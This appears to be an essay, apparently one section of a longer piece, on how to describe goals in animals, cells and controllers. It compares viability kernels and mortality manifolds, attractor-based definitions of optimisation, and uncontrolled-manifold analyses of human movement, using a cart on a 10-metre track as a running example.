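Few systems have a kernel with such a simple formula, and the grid used to compute one becomes very large once a system has more than four or five variables. Saint-Pierre's method also approaches the true kernel from outside, so the result generally includes some non-viable states, though fewer on a finer grid, as *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) explains. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) avoids marking unsafe states as safe by computing a value function that is conservative at any grid resolution.

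Dividing time into steps can also change which states are viable. Under the growth equation d*x*/d*t* = 5*x*(1 − *x*), a population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. Under the discrete rule *x*ₙ₊₁ = 5*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), a population of 0.5 jumps to 1.25. Aubin shows that under this rule the viability kernel of the interval, the set of starting points from which the population never leaves it, shrinks to a Cantor set. This fractal has infinitely many points but contains no unbroken stretch of the interval.

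### Death on the way to safety

The viability kernel contains the states from which a system could survive if it acted well. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, include an organism's behaviour in its equations to study whether it will actually survive from a given state. They call a starting state asymptotically viable if the organism stays alive for ever, and transiently viable if it dies after a finite time.

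In their framework, an organism dies when its state is on the boundary of the allowed region and moving outwards. This is the condition *F*(*x*)·*n* > 0, where *F*(*x*) is the velocity of the system through its state space and *n* is the outward direction at right angles to the boundary. The organism's variables then drop out of the model. Dying may take a long time, but it happens inside the allowed region, and the equations for the living organism do not apply beyond the boundary.

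This is why predicting survival from attractors and their basins can give the wrong answer. Suppose the cart's controller brakes at only half strength when the cart is moving away from the midpoint, then brings it gently back to rest there. On an endless track, the cart would return to the midpoint from every starting state, so every state would be in the attractor's basin. On the real track, a cart at 9 metres with an outward speed of 1.2 needs 1.44 metres to stop and runs off the end. Full braking would have stopped it in 0.72 metres, so its starting state was in the kernel.

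McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025) argue in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* that researchers make a similar mistake with cells. Models of cell death often identify life and death with different attractors, without checking whether the cell crosses a lethal limit before it reaches either. The intermediate states matter in practice because a cell with moderate DNA damage sometimes recovers and sometimes dies while its repair processes are still working.

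McShaffrey and Beer look for points where the system moves exactly along the boundary. They call such a point a mortality point if the organism survives from it. Running the equations backwards from a mortality point traces a "mortality manifold", a curve or surface that separates starting states that lead to survival from those that lead to death. For the cart that brakes at half strength, standing still at 10 metres is a mortality point, and the manifold is the curve *x* = 10 − *v*². With full braking, the same construction gives *x* = 10 − *v*²/2, which is the edge of the kernel.

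McShaffrey and Beer add two other dividing surfaces. An ordering manifold separates states that lead to different causes of death, and consists of the paths that end by breaking two limits at once. A collapse manifold is for models with several organisms, where one death changes the survivors' prospects. It extends a dividing line among the survivors' states back to the time before that death.

In the simplest of the three models used to test the method, a cell contains two molecules that speed up each other's production. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1 or if their total exceeds 20, which makes it burst. The model has an attractor at concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7, a safe total of 18.5. But a cell that starts with 9.9 of each has a total of 19.8 and rising, and it bursts in less than one unit of time. A million simulated starting states fell into one region of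 survival and one region for each of the three ways to die, and the calculated curves accounted for all the borders between them.

In the next model, the cell moves along a line with a different food at each end, always towards the food for the molecule it has less of. Simulations near starvation showed thin alternating bands in which the cell died for lack of one molecule or the other. McShaffrey and Beer used the ordering manifold to show that the bands join up outside the slices they had sampled. Their calculations also revealed two thin regions where the cell dies that a million simulations in each slice had missed.

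In the last model, by-products of one cell help a second cell grow, while the second cell hinders the first. Alone, the second cell has no attractor and dies, except at one exact balance point that the smallest disturbance would upset. Together, both cells can settle at safe concentrations. An organism's viable states can therefore depend on which other organisms are alive. This makes larger groups hard to analyse, because each extra organism doubles the number of possible sets of survivors, giving 1,024 for ten organisms.

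McShaffrey and Beer designed these models to demonstrate the method, and none represents a particular real cell. But the main result does not depend on biological detail. If a system can cross a limit on its way to a safe resting point, knowing the resting point is not enough to predict whether the system will survive.

### Norms from a viability space

A boundary between life and death does not by itself distinguish an animal that is doing well from one in trouble. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, try to derive that distinction from the way an organism maintains itself. Their simulated cell contains a chemical A that turns food F into more of itself and also decays. Its concentration changes at the rate

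d*A*/d*t* = −0.075*A*³ + 0.5*FA*² − *A*.

With food fixed at 1.4, a cell settles at 7.57 of A if it starts with more than about 1.76, and decays to nothing if it starts with less. If food stays below about 1.09, every cell decays. The cell's own chemistry and food supply therefore determine the threshold, and Barandiaran and Egbert did not have to choose it.

They call a state viable if the cell will survive under present conditions, and precarious if it will die unless conditions change. Some living states are terminal, because even the fastest possible increase in food would come too late. For each precarious state, they calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell, and they call the result a normative field. A cell needs a larger increase when its supply of A is nearly depleted, because it has less time left.

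On this account, behaviour follows the norm when it changes the food supply in the direction the cell needs. Barandiaran and Egbert simulated cells that swim towards food erratically, as bacteria do. One cell took two wrong turns but survived. Another was heading the right way near the end but moved too slowly and died. By this norm, the first cell's two turns were mistakes and the second cell's last movements were correct, regardless of whether the cell survived.

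This is a norm for judging behaviour and does not explain what produces it. Barandiaran and Egbert stress that nothing in the cell's present state specifies the norm, which depends on what would happen under other conditions. The simulated cell follows a fixed rule for climbing food gradients and does not respond to its own level of A. The rule works because more food is always good for this cell. If too much food could burst the cell, the same rule would sometimes kill it.

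A more basic worry is that many things persist within limits. A candle flame lasts as long as it has enough wax and oxygen, but few people would say that it has a goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson's *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that persistence is therefore too weak a test for agency, and that the origin of the norms matters. A user decides what temperature a thermostat should keep, whereas a cell continually rebuilds the parts that keep it alive. The paper also requires an agent to anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its environment accordingly. If the paper is right, a viability description can fit a system that has no goal in any stronger sense.

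### Who draws the boundary

McShaffrey and Beer assumed the limits of 0.1 and 20 in their cell. Limits that a modeller imposes are extrinsic. An intrinsic limit comes from the system's own organisation and lies where the processes that maintain the system break down. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) shows how to calculate one for a very simple case.

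Beer and colleagues take their example from the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a small pattern that re-forms itself as it moves diagonally across the grid. They worked out which processes keep the glider going, then considered every possible arrangement of the 78 squares in and around it. About 144 quadrillion arrangements contain a glider in the centre, but it persists to the next step in only about one in 800 of them. The others form the boundary, because the glider exists in them but is about to break up.

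The boundary in this calculation depends on what counts as the end of a glider. Beer and colleagues treated any disruption of the pattern as its end, and acknowledge that the boundary would move if a glider counted as surviving when it re-formed immediately afterwards. It is also hard to say when a real cell has died. Biologists once thought that a cell was committed to self-destruction when the outer membranes of its mitochondria became porous, but McShaffrey and colleagues cite later work in which such cells recovered. Dormant cells with almost no metabolism can also revive. Experimenters usually measure signs of death because they have no direct test for it.

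Describing a goal with viability theory still takes judgement, but often less than describing it with a utility function. Ecologists can disagree about the exact temperature that kills a fish and still agree that 60 degrees will, and experiments can narrow the disagreement. But no experiment on the cart would show whether the penalty for a crash should be 100 points or 1,000, because that depends on what the designer cares about.

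### Choosing among viable paths

The cart can stay on the track by standing still at 5 metres, by rolling slowly between 2 and 8, or in many other ways. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) notes that, once a manager knows the kernel, choosing suitable actions at each step is a separate problem.

In *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions* (1989), Aubin and Frankowska developed one proposal, which is to change course only when survival requires it. In a simple version, the cart's controller would keep its current acceleration until the regulation map ruled it out. A cart coasting to the right at 1 metre per second would coast to 9.5 metres, brake fully and stop at 10. The same acceleration would then carry it left to the midpoint, where it would be moving at about 3.2 metres per second with just enough track left to stop.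 It would keep moving back and forth between the two ends for ever. If the controller instead used the smallest acceleration the map allowed, the cart would stop at 10 metres and stay there, where the slightest push to the right would destroy it. Few designers would want either rule, although both keep the cart viable.

Viability theory can include more specific goals. Aubin defines a capture basin as the set of states from which a system can reach a target set in finite time without leaving the allowed region on the way. If the target is standing still at 5 metres, the cart's capture basin is its whole kernel, because a cart that can stop can then drive to that point. Requiring the cart to reach the target and stay there rules out endless racing, but it does not determine whether the cart should take the four-second run or the six-second one.

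A defender of viability can reply that this gap is often accurate. If an animal's survival does not depend on which tree it rests under, a description that ranks the trees may attribute a preference the animal does not have. The regulation map also leaves room for habit, accident and any other aims the system has. This reply seems good where the differences between viable paths are trivial, but less convincing when an animal reliably chooses one safe path over another, because a description that permits both omits a predictable part of its behaviour.

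Risk is a harder problem. Aubin's theory can allow for disturbances of unknown probability by requiring the system to survive all of them. If one shove might speed it up by as much as 0.5 metres per second, a cart at 9 metres has to stay below about 0.91 metres per second. But this test cannot distinguish a 1% chance of a crash from a 0.1% chance. The faulty brakes in the earlier example could destroy the cart on either run, so both runs fail. Random noise can leave no safe states at all. McShaffrey and Beer note that every starting state is then transiently viable, and the useful question is how long the organism can expect to live. Preliminary work with moderate noise suggests that mortality manifolds blur into bands where expected lifespan changes steeply. But comparing lifespans or odds of survival brings back a number to maximise.

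### Organisms that die to reproduce

Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. If a salmon's goal is to keep its essential variables within limits, this spawning run, its most impressive goal-directed behaviour, counts as a failure. Cells in an animal's body also destroy themselves through apoptosis, an orderly process that packages their remains so that they don't trigger an immune reaction. McShaffrey and Beer's framework can distinguish apoptosis from accidental death, because it classifies deaths by which limit the cell breaks, but this only describes how the cell dies and doesn't explain why a cell would have machinery for destroying itself.

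One answer is to consider the survival of a different individual. Apoptosis can help keep a body alive, and spawning sustains a salmon population. McShaffrey and Beer suggest that their framework could treat cell division as an event that ends one individual and adds variables for its successors. They also cite recent work that uses the same mathematics to study extinction risk in animal populations.

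This deals with the counterexample but leaves open whether the relevant unit is the cell, the body or the population. Barandiaran and Egbert derive norms from the organism's present organisation, and contrast their approach with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that the norms for a trait come from what natural selection favoured it for. For the spawning salmon, Millikan's view gives the more natural answer. Moving the boundary to the population also omits differences in reproductive success. A population can persist if each salmon leaves one surviving descendant on average, but natural selection favours a salmon that leaves two over a salmon that leaves one.

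## The case for attractors

A viability description fits the spawning salmon poorly because the salmon swims out of the region where it can survive. Its destination, however, is easy to predict, wherever in the ocean it starts and whatever detours it makes. An attractor description captures this regularity by specifying where a system ends up, from which starting states and after which disturbances, without specifying how much better that outcome is than any other.

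### Optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) argues that a computer program solving an equation and a team of people building a house both belong to optimising systems. Such a system tends to move from any state in a large basin of attraction towards a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint acknowledges that this is very close to what mathematicians call an attractor.

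The program finds the square root of 2 by making (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with an estimate of *x*, computes the slope of the function there and moves the estimate downhill. If each step is 0.05 times the slope, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then about 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.2, and it converges as before. Most software is much more fragile, and changing a variable while a web server is handling a request will probably cause an error or a crash.

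The program's basin is smaller than Flint suggests. The essay allows any number as a starting estimate, but starting at −1 leads to the other root, −√2. With steps of this size, an estimate of 10 jumps to −186 and then keeps moving further away.

Flint imagines sealing builders in a chamber with materials, food, beds, power and a blueprint for a house. If an intruder takes down a wall one night, the builders put it back the next day. The chamber and its contents therefore tend towards a state that includes the finished house, unless the disturbance kills the builders or ruins the materials.

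Flint treats the builders and the house as one system because many systems have no clear division between an engine that optimises and an object it works on. A tree grows from a seed towards its full size. If it loses a branch, it grows others, and if someone cuts it down, it may sprout a new trunk. Its final shape varies, but the set of full-grown trees is tiny compared with all the ways of arranging the same atoms. No part of the tree is the engine, not even the DNA, which does nothing without the cells that read it. Natural selection explains where the seed came from but does not drive this tree's growth.

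Flint uses the same idea to answer a puzzle from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. People without a working liver cannot earn money, so some definitions of optimisation seem to count the liver as an optimiser of its owner's income. Flint thinks that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

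Many systems do not meet the definition. If we move one ball while others are rolling around a billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. If we nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back a drop that has escaped, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

### The cart as a spring and damper

The cart has an attractor if its controller imitates a spring and a damper. Near the middle of the track, the controller sets the acceleration to

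*a* = −(*x* − 5) − 1.414*v*.

The first term pulls the cart towards 5 metres, as a spring would. The second provides damping by opposing the cart's motion. The number 1.414 is √2, a value for which this law also minimises the total of a certain penalty over time. With much less damping, the cart would swing for longer, and with much more it would creep towards the middle. If we release the cart at rest from 4 metres, it passes the midpoint after about 3.3 seconds, overshoots by about 4 centimetres and then settles.

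During the overshoot, the cart's distance from the midpoint increases, so we cannot prove that it settles by showing that this distance always falls. Energy works better. For a cart with a mass of one kilogram, the energy of the spring and the motion is

*E* = ½(*x* − 5)² + ½*v*²,

and it changes at the rate

d*E*/d*t* = (*x* − 5)*v* + *va* = −1.414*v*².

The spring terms cancel, leaving a quantity that is never positive, so energy never rises and *E* is a Lyapunov function. Energy stops falling only while the cart is still, and the spring term sets the cart moving again unless it is at the midpoint. The cart can therefore stay at rest only at 5 metres. In the run from 4 metres, *E* starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.005 by the time the cart first passes the midpoint.

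The energy function also gives a range of shoves from which the cart is certain to recover. As long as *E* is at most 1/6, the law never requires more than the controller's maximum acceleration of 1. Since energy never rises, a cart that starts below this level stays below it. A shove of 0.5 metres per second at the midpoint raises *E* to 0.125, so the cart will return. It travels about 23 centimetres before turning back.

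This proof fails further out. At 8 metres and an outward speed of 1, the law requires braking at 4.4 metres per second squared, but the controller can supply only 1, and *E* rises for a while. On an endless track the cart would still come back, though we would need a different function to prove it. On the real track it also has to turn round before it reaches the end.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

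A steel spring and an oil-filled damper could produce this motion, and so could a computer-controlled motor. Both versions have the same attractor. Flint proposes three measures that help distinguish such systems.

A system's robustness is how many kinds of perturbation it can absorb, and how large they can be. Both carts recover from a moderate shove. If someone tilts the track so that gravity adds 0.2 metres per second squared to the right, both settle at 5.2 metres instead of 5. A programmer could correct this by making the computer add up past errors and push harder until the cart returned to 5. But one changed bit in memory could disable the computer, a weakness the spring lacks. Flint makes a similar comparison between a ball in a valley and the same ball with a robot that lifts it over barriers. The robot lets the ball reach the bottom despite more kinds of obstacle, but adds more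 ways for a tiny fault to stop it.

Duality is the extent to which we can separate the engine from the object. In the computer-controlled version, the computer and motor are clearly the engine and the cart is the object, whereas a tree has no such division.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it equally robust. The computer may store its target as the binary number 101, or 5. Changing one digit gives 111, and the cart then settles at 7 metres. Getting the same result with the steel spring requires moving its anchor two metres along the track, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells. Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards something like the concept of an agent. It seems closer than robustness to what people ordinarily mean by having a goal, because a system that is easy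 to retarget probably stores its target somewhere.

### How improbable the outcome is

An older measure depends only on the outcome, not on what happens after a push. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) finds the fraction *p* of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one in the optimiser's preference ordering, and defines optimisation power as log₂(1/*p*) bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so *p* is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits, compared with 3 bits for the best outcome.

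For the cart, *p* can be the probability of stopping at least as close to the midpoint without any control. If an uncontrolled cart is equally likely to stop anywhere on the 10-metre track, then *p* is 1 in 100 for a cart that stops 5 centimetres from the midpoint, which gives a score of about 6.6 bits. Each time the error halves, the score rises by one bit.

The score depends on what we expect to happen by default. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair (2023) imagines probes landing on a planet covered in cloud. They roll together in a few places, which is surprising until we learn that the planet has large craters. Similarly, if the track sagged so that uncontrolled carts always stopped somewhere in its middle metre, the cart's error of 5 centimetres would score only about 3.3 bits. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective way to choose this default.

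A high score can also come from luck. An uncontrolled cart might happen to stop 5 centimetres from the midpoint and earn the same 6.6 bits, but a shove would send it somewhere else. A powerful system can also score low. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is to prevent a particular coin from landing heads. It might destroy the coin and then build an enormous installation around a star to make sure it had not been tricked, but the measure would give it at most about 1 bit. Flint's approach would take into account all the interference the AI could overcome.

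Bits do not measure difficulty either. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the digits must form a sound file of a pleasant song. This scores lower because far more sequences qualify, yet it is much harder to do. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we can see the short program that solves it, and that someone guessing blindly would find it harder than the second.

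The two approaches are closer than these examples suggest, because Yudkowsky also thinks it is useful to call something an optimiser when we can disturb it in ways that make its next steps unpredictable but leave its final outcome easy to predict. Disturbing a system seems to tell us more about its goal than counting bits does, because it can show whether the system corrects its course or reached the outcome by luck. Bits are still useful for comparing how precisely two systems hit the same target.

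### Trivial attractors

If a system counts as optimising whenever it ends up in a small set of states, many ordinary physical processes are optimisation. In a comment on Flint's essay, Vivek Hebbar noted that a metal bar with hot and cold patches evens out to a uniform temperature, and does so again if someone heats one end. Another commenter, crediting the example to Ramana Kumar, asked whether adding a large black hole to a galaxy makes the galaxy a system that optimises for a bigger black hole. Flint replied that it does, comparing the galaxy to a ball rolling downhill, and conceded that his definition did not yet define agency well.

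Hebbar also worried that every closed physical system might count as optimising for disorder, since the second law of thermodynamics makes disorder the usual end state. Flint had tried to rule this out in the essay by arguing that disordered states make up nearly all possible states, so they are not a small target. Hebbar replied that the size of the target depends on how we count states.

A box of 100 coins illustrates the disagreement. If we shake it, we will probably get between 40 and 60 heads. That range includes 21 of the 101 possible totals, but about 96% of the possible arrangements of heads and tails. The target is therefore a small share of the possible states if we define a state as a total, but nearly all of them if we define it as an arrangement. Hebbar thought totals were usually the better choice, because the quantities we care about, such as temperature, are more like totals.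 If he is right, a disordered outcome can count as a small target.

An attractor description can show a system going from many states to few without contradicting the second law, because it includes only some of the variables. This answers another commenter's objection that no closed physical system can really go from many states to few, because its entropy tends to rise. When a damper slows the cart, the energy of its motion heats the oil, and the oil's molecules can then be in more arrangements than before. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) lists dumping waste heat into the environment as one of three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of something without reducing total entropy.

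An observer who is free to choose the variables can also inflate a system's score. A commenter on Flint's essay suggested adding dummy variables that the system resets to zero at each step. Ten extra on-off variables make the basin 1,024 times larger while the target set stays the same size. If we measure optimisation by comparing the sizes of the two sets, the cart's score rises by 10 bits with no real improvement. The commenter considered requiring the simplest suitable state space, but doubted that observers would agree on which one that was.

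This is a serious problem for any absolute score, but a smaller one for comparisons. If we describe two controllers in the same state space, the dummy variables add 10 bits to both scores and leave the difference unchanged. They also don't affect whether the cart comes back after a shove.

### Goals without a target to reach

Other critics found the definition too narrow. A program can minimise (*x* − 3)² by setting its derivative, 2(*x* − 3), to zero and solving for *x*. A commenter argued that this looks like optimisation, even though the program has no running estimate that moves towards the answer. Someone else replied that the computer still passes through a series of states, so its initial state could serve as the starting point. But having a path through state space does not make the program recover if someone changes a number halfway through.

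It seems better to accept that one-shot solvers fall outside the definition, because the difference matters in practice. Suppose the cart's controller plans the four-second run from 1 metre to 5 in advance and follows the plan without checking the cart's position. If a shove adds 0.5 metres per second halfway through, the cart will be at 6 metres and still rolling when the plan ends, and it will run off the track eight seconds later. Although the plan was optimal for the expected conditions, it did not make 5 metres an attractor for the cart.

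A driver who wants to go as fast as possible has no target set, because at any speed they would prefer to go faster. The commenter who described the black hole used this example to argue for replacing the target set with a utility function. Flint agreed that a target set cannot represent a goal that has a direction but no endpoint, but he was reluctant to use an ordering of states, because an observer can always invent one in which a system's actual path goes upwards. He wanted the definition to identify systems that return to their course after being pushed off it.

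An attractor can accurately describe a system's behaviour under one set of conditions without being its goal. The top speed of a real vehicle is an example. Suppose our cart is on an endless track and air resistance slows it by 0.1*v. At full power it approaches 10 metres per second from any starting speed, so that speed is an attractor. If we halve the air resistance, it approaches 20 metres per second, whereas a cart with cruise control set to 10 would stay at 10.

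A goal of preserving the present state causes a different difficulty for Flint's definition. One commenter imagined a highly capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in its current position, and stops caring once someone disturbs it. The basin and the target set are then the same, so the definition excludes the AI along with the bottle cap. We could try to fix this by including more of the surroundings in the system's state. If a cat approaches the board and the AI shuts the door, the system moves from a state with a threat to one without. This separates the AI from a bottle cap, which does not respond to threats. But viability theory describes the goal more simply, as an allowed region that the AI tries never to leave.

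### Uninteresting optimisers

Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematical foundations of agency, counts even very simple systems with attractors as optimisers in its wiki page *Defining optimization*. The page grants that such systems do not seem impressive and treats agents as the more interesting class. Altair wrote the wiki and notes in *About this wiki* that others at Dovetail may hold different views.

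Under Altair's own definition, in *Order-theoretic optimization*, a system optimises when its path moves up some ordering of its states. This requires no target set, and it covers the driver who always wants to go faster and, still, a ball rolling downhill. Comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually requires additional information, such as a probability for each state. In a comment on the earlier draft, Altair acknowledged the problem that had worried Flint: an observer could declare whatever path a system followed to be the ordering.

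Altair prefers to define optimisation broadly and then study agents as a special case. The draft contrasts a crater with a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. Almost any object will roll to the bottom of the crater, whatever its internal structure, but the rocket needs working sensors, engines and computers to reach its destination. Both systems bring things to a small set of places, so they must differ in something other than having a target.

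A reviewer of Flint's essay thought that it left out learning. An agent can bring about its goal in many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that without this condition, a theory of dangerous optimisers would group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, even though these problems require very different solutions.

The spring-and-damper controller does not learn in this sense. If someone reversed its connections, it would make every error worse, as would the autopilot that Ashby compared with his homeostat.

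## The case for target manifolds

The spring-and-damper controller always brings the cart back to the same point, but many goals leave a system free to finish in different places. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein noticed this freedom in blacksmiths, whose hammers followed a more consistent path from one blow to the next than their bodies did. *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* (Martin, Reimann and Schöner, 2019) points out problems with his comparison, including that it directly compared variation in the hammer's position, which is a distance, with variation in the smith's posture, which is a set of angles. Later experiments with better methods supported the basic observation.

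To hit the anvil, the smith must control a few quantities, such as where the hammer lands, but most of the smith's joints are free to vary. The postures that put the hammer in the right place form the target manifold, and the smith needs to correct only errors that lead off it.

### Two carts and one total

Suppose two carts run on parallel 10-metre tracks, and all that matters is that their positions satisfy *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 10. For simplicity, we ignore speed and assume the controller can move each cart any distance. The target manifold is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

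The carts stand at (5, 5) when someone pushes the first one to 6 metres. Their total is now 11, so the controller has to bring it back to 10. If the effort of moving a cart is the square of the distance, sending the first cart back to 5 takes 1² = 1. Moving both carts back by half a metre takes 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, the least effort that fully restores the total, and leaves them at (5.5, 4.5). The second cart moves although nobody pushed it, and the first doesn't return to 5.

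The push of (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The controller reverses the first part, which changes the total, but not the second, which slides the carts along the line. If someone had pushed the carts from (5, 5) to (6, 4), the controller would have done nothing.

The line determines which errors need correcting, but not where the carts should rejoin it, which depends on the effort needed to move each cart. If moving the second cart took four times as much effort, the repair requiring the least effort would end at (5.2, 4.8). The line also leaves out the ends of the tracks. If someone keeps pushing the first cart a metre to the right, each push and repair shifts the carts half a metre in opposite directions. After nine pushes they stand at (9.5, 0.5), and the tenth push sends the first cart off its track. A controller that has to withstand repeated pushes like these needs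 an allowed region as well as a target manifold.

### Measuring what is controlled

In 1999 the movement scientists John Scholz and Gregor Schöner turned the idea into a test. They used the term "uncontrolled manifold" for the set of body positions that leave some quantity unchanged, because movement within that set doesn't need to be controlled. For example, an arm drawing on a table can bend at three joints, the shoulder, elbow and wrist, but two numbers are enough to specify the fingertip's position. Each fingertip position therefore has a curve of possible postures.

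The test starts with a guess about what the nervous system controls. The experimenter records many repetitions of a movement and finds the average posture at a given moment. Each repetition deviates from this average, and the experimenter splits the deviation into a part along the manifold, δ∥, and a part across it, δ⊥. If the manifold is curved, a straight approximation near the average posture takes its place. With *n* joint angles, *d* quantities fixed by the task and *N* repetitions, the two variances are

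*V*∥ = Σ|δ∥|² / ((*n* − *d*)*N*) and *V*⊥ = Σ|δ⊥|² / (*d**N*).

Dividing by *n* − *d* and by *d* makes the comparison fair when the manifold has more dimensions than there are directions across it. The guess passes the test if *V*∥ is clearly larger than *V*⊥.

Suppose the two carts finish four runs at (7, 3), (3, 7), (5.5, 5.5) and (4.5, 4.5), which average (5, 5). The first two runs deviate from the average only along the line, each by a squared distance of 8, and the last two deviate only across it, each by 0.5. This gives *V*∥ = 16/4 = 4 and *V*⊥ = 1/4 = 0.25, a ratio of 16. If separate controllers sent each cart back to 5 metres with unrelated errors of the same size, the ratio would be about 1.

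Scholz and Schöner tried the test on nine adults aged 22 to 28 as they stood up from a chair. Cameras tracked markers on the left side of the body to measure the angles of eight segments, including the foot, thigh, trunk and forearm. The participants stood up under three conditions, which were normally on a firm platform, in stiff ski boots that restricted their ankles, and on a padded block less than 8 centimetres wide. Scholz and Schöner analysed ten attempts per condition, mainly at 45, 60 and 75% of the way through the movement, and tested whether the body was controlling its centre of mass, its head or its hand.

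The centre of mass passed in every condition and at all three points, with a ratio of *V*∥ to *V*⊥ generally more than twice that for the head or the hand. The horizontal position of the head passed by a small margin, but its height failed. Once people had left the seat, their body segments varied more in ways that changed the height of the head than in ways that preserved it. Head height was still about as consistent as horizontal head position, because the joints are nearly straight by then and small changes in their angles hardly affect it. Looking only for the position that varied least would therefore have missed this difference.

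The hand also passed the test, which Scholz and Schöner had not expected, since it has no obvious role in standing up. They suspected that telling participants not to push off from their knees or throw their arms back may have made them control their hands more than usual.

### Two weaknesses of the test

The ratio depends on the coordinates used to describe the body. *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* (2010) uses the uncontrolled manifold method as its main illustration of this problem. Suppose two unconnected carts have positions *x*₁ and *x*₂ that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Measured in these coordinates, the ratio is 1. But an experimenter could instead record *x*₁ and the gap between the carts, *x*₂ − *x*₁, much as one might measure the elbow relative to the upper arm. The total *x*₁ + *x*₂ is then twice the first number plus the second. The variance is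 now 2.6 along the new target line and 0.4 across it, a ratio of 6.5, although neither cart compensates for the other.

Scholz and Schöner measured each segment's angle from the horizontal, and angles between neighbouring segments could have given different ratios. Their comparison of the centre of mass with the head and hand is probably more reliable than any single ratio, because they used the same kind of angle throughout, although the number of segments differed.

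A high ratio of variation along the manifold to variation away from it can also come from differences between attempts. *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production* (2025) builds on experiments in which people pressed with two fingers to produce a set total force. Some of the variation along the manifold came from people dividing the force differently on each attempt, and some from one finger compensating for the other during an attempt. Someone who chooses a new division for each attempt and keeps it fixed throughout will produce a lot of variation along the manifold without making any selective corrections.

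### The manifold as the result of minimising a cost

If people do correct selectively, it may be because this is the best way to control a noisy body, as Todorov and Jordan argued in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002). They assumed that the nervous system approximates a feedback rule that minimises an expected total cost, which combines task errors with the effort of motor commands. They called the resulting behaviour minimal intervention, because the rule corrects only deviations that interfere with the task.

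Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort and adds noise, because the random error in a muscle's force grows with the size of the command. Suppose each movement of a cart misses by a random amount whose standard deviation is 10% of the distance. Returning the first cart from 6 metres to 5 then leaves a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in the total. If each cart moves half a metre instead, the two errors have standard deviations of 5 centimetres each and partly cancel, leaving about 7 centimetres in the total. The repair that ignores the original positions is therefore more accurate and takes less effort.

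Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, derive the result for a broad class of systems. Let *v*(*x*) be the lowest expected cost still to come from state *x*. The best command is

*u*\* = −*R*⁻¹*B*ᵀ∇*v*(*x*),

where ∇*v* is the slope of *v*, *B* describes how commands change the state, and *R* is the penalty on commands, including an allowance for the noise they add. The controller pushes the system downhill on *v*, and where *v* is flat it does nothing. Todorov and Jordan define a deviation as redundant if it leaves *v* unchanged, which also works in the middle of a movement, when the hand has not yet reached any target.

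For the carts, suppose the controller makes a single correction to minimise a penalty equal to the squared remaining error, (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 10)², plus half the sum of the squared movements. After the push to (6, 5), the best correction moves each cart back by 0.4 metres, to (5.6, 4.6), leaving a total of 10.2. The penalty is 0.04 for the error plus 0.16 for the movement, or 0.20. A full repair would move each cart back by 0.5 metres and give a penalty of 0.25. From any starting position (*x*₁, *x*₂), the lowest achievable penalty is 0.2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 10)², which is zero on the target line and increases with distance from it. The controller moves the carts towards this line and leaves movement along it uncorrected, although neither behaviour was specified separately, because the penalty depends on the carts' positions only through their total.

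Todorov and Jordan simulated almost the same task. Two masses started together and had to stop with the midpoint between them at zero, while feedback about their position, speed and force arrived 50 milliseconds late. The final positions spread out along the line of acceptable pairs. When the task was changed so that the masses had to stop at the same place, wherever that was, the final positions spread out along the new line. In another simulation, a point had to pass through two intermediate targets, and shrinking one target reduced the variation at that target. An experiment with people closely matched the predicted pattern.

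They also prove that a controller generally does worse on a task when it must meet an unnecessary requirement, such as following a prescribed path. This counts against theories in which the brain first plans one exact path and then tries to reproduce it.

### Two readings of the same pattern

On the scalar reading, the manifold is a by-product of the cost function, which describes the system more completely. The target line includes no trade-off between error and effort, so it doesn't imply that the carts should stop at a total of 10.2. The cost function determines that total, the size of every other correction, and where the carts rejoin the line.

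A defender of manifolds can reply that the experiments support the line much better than they support any particular cost function. Squaring the error in the total, taking its absolute size or raising it to the fourth power would all produce the same target line. Researchers have proposed many cost functions for human movement. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of computational models, mentions theories based on smooth joint forces, smooth hand paths and the noise in motor commands. A description that specifies only which errors matter could still hold if researchers changed their minds about all of these.

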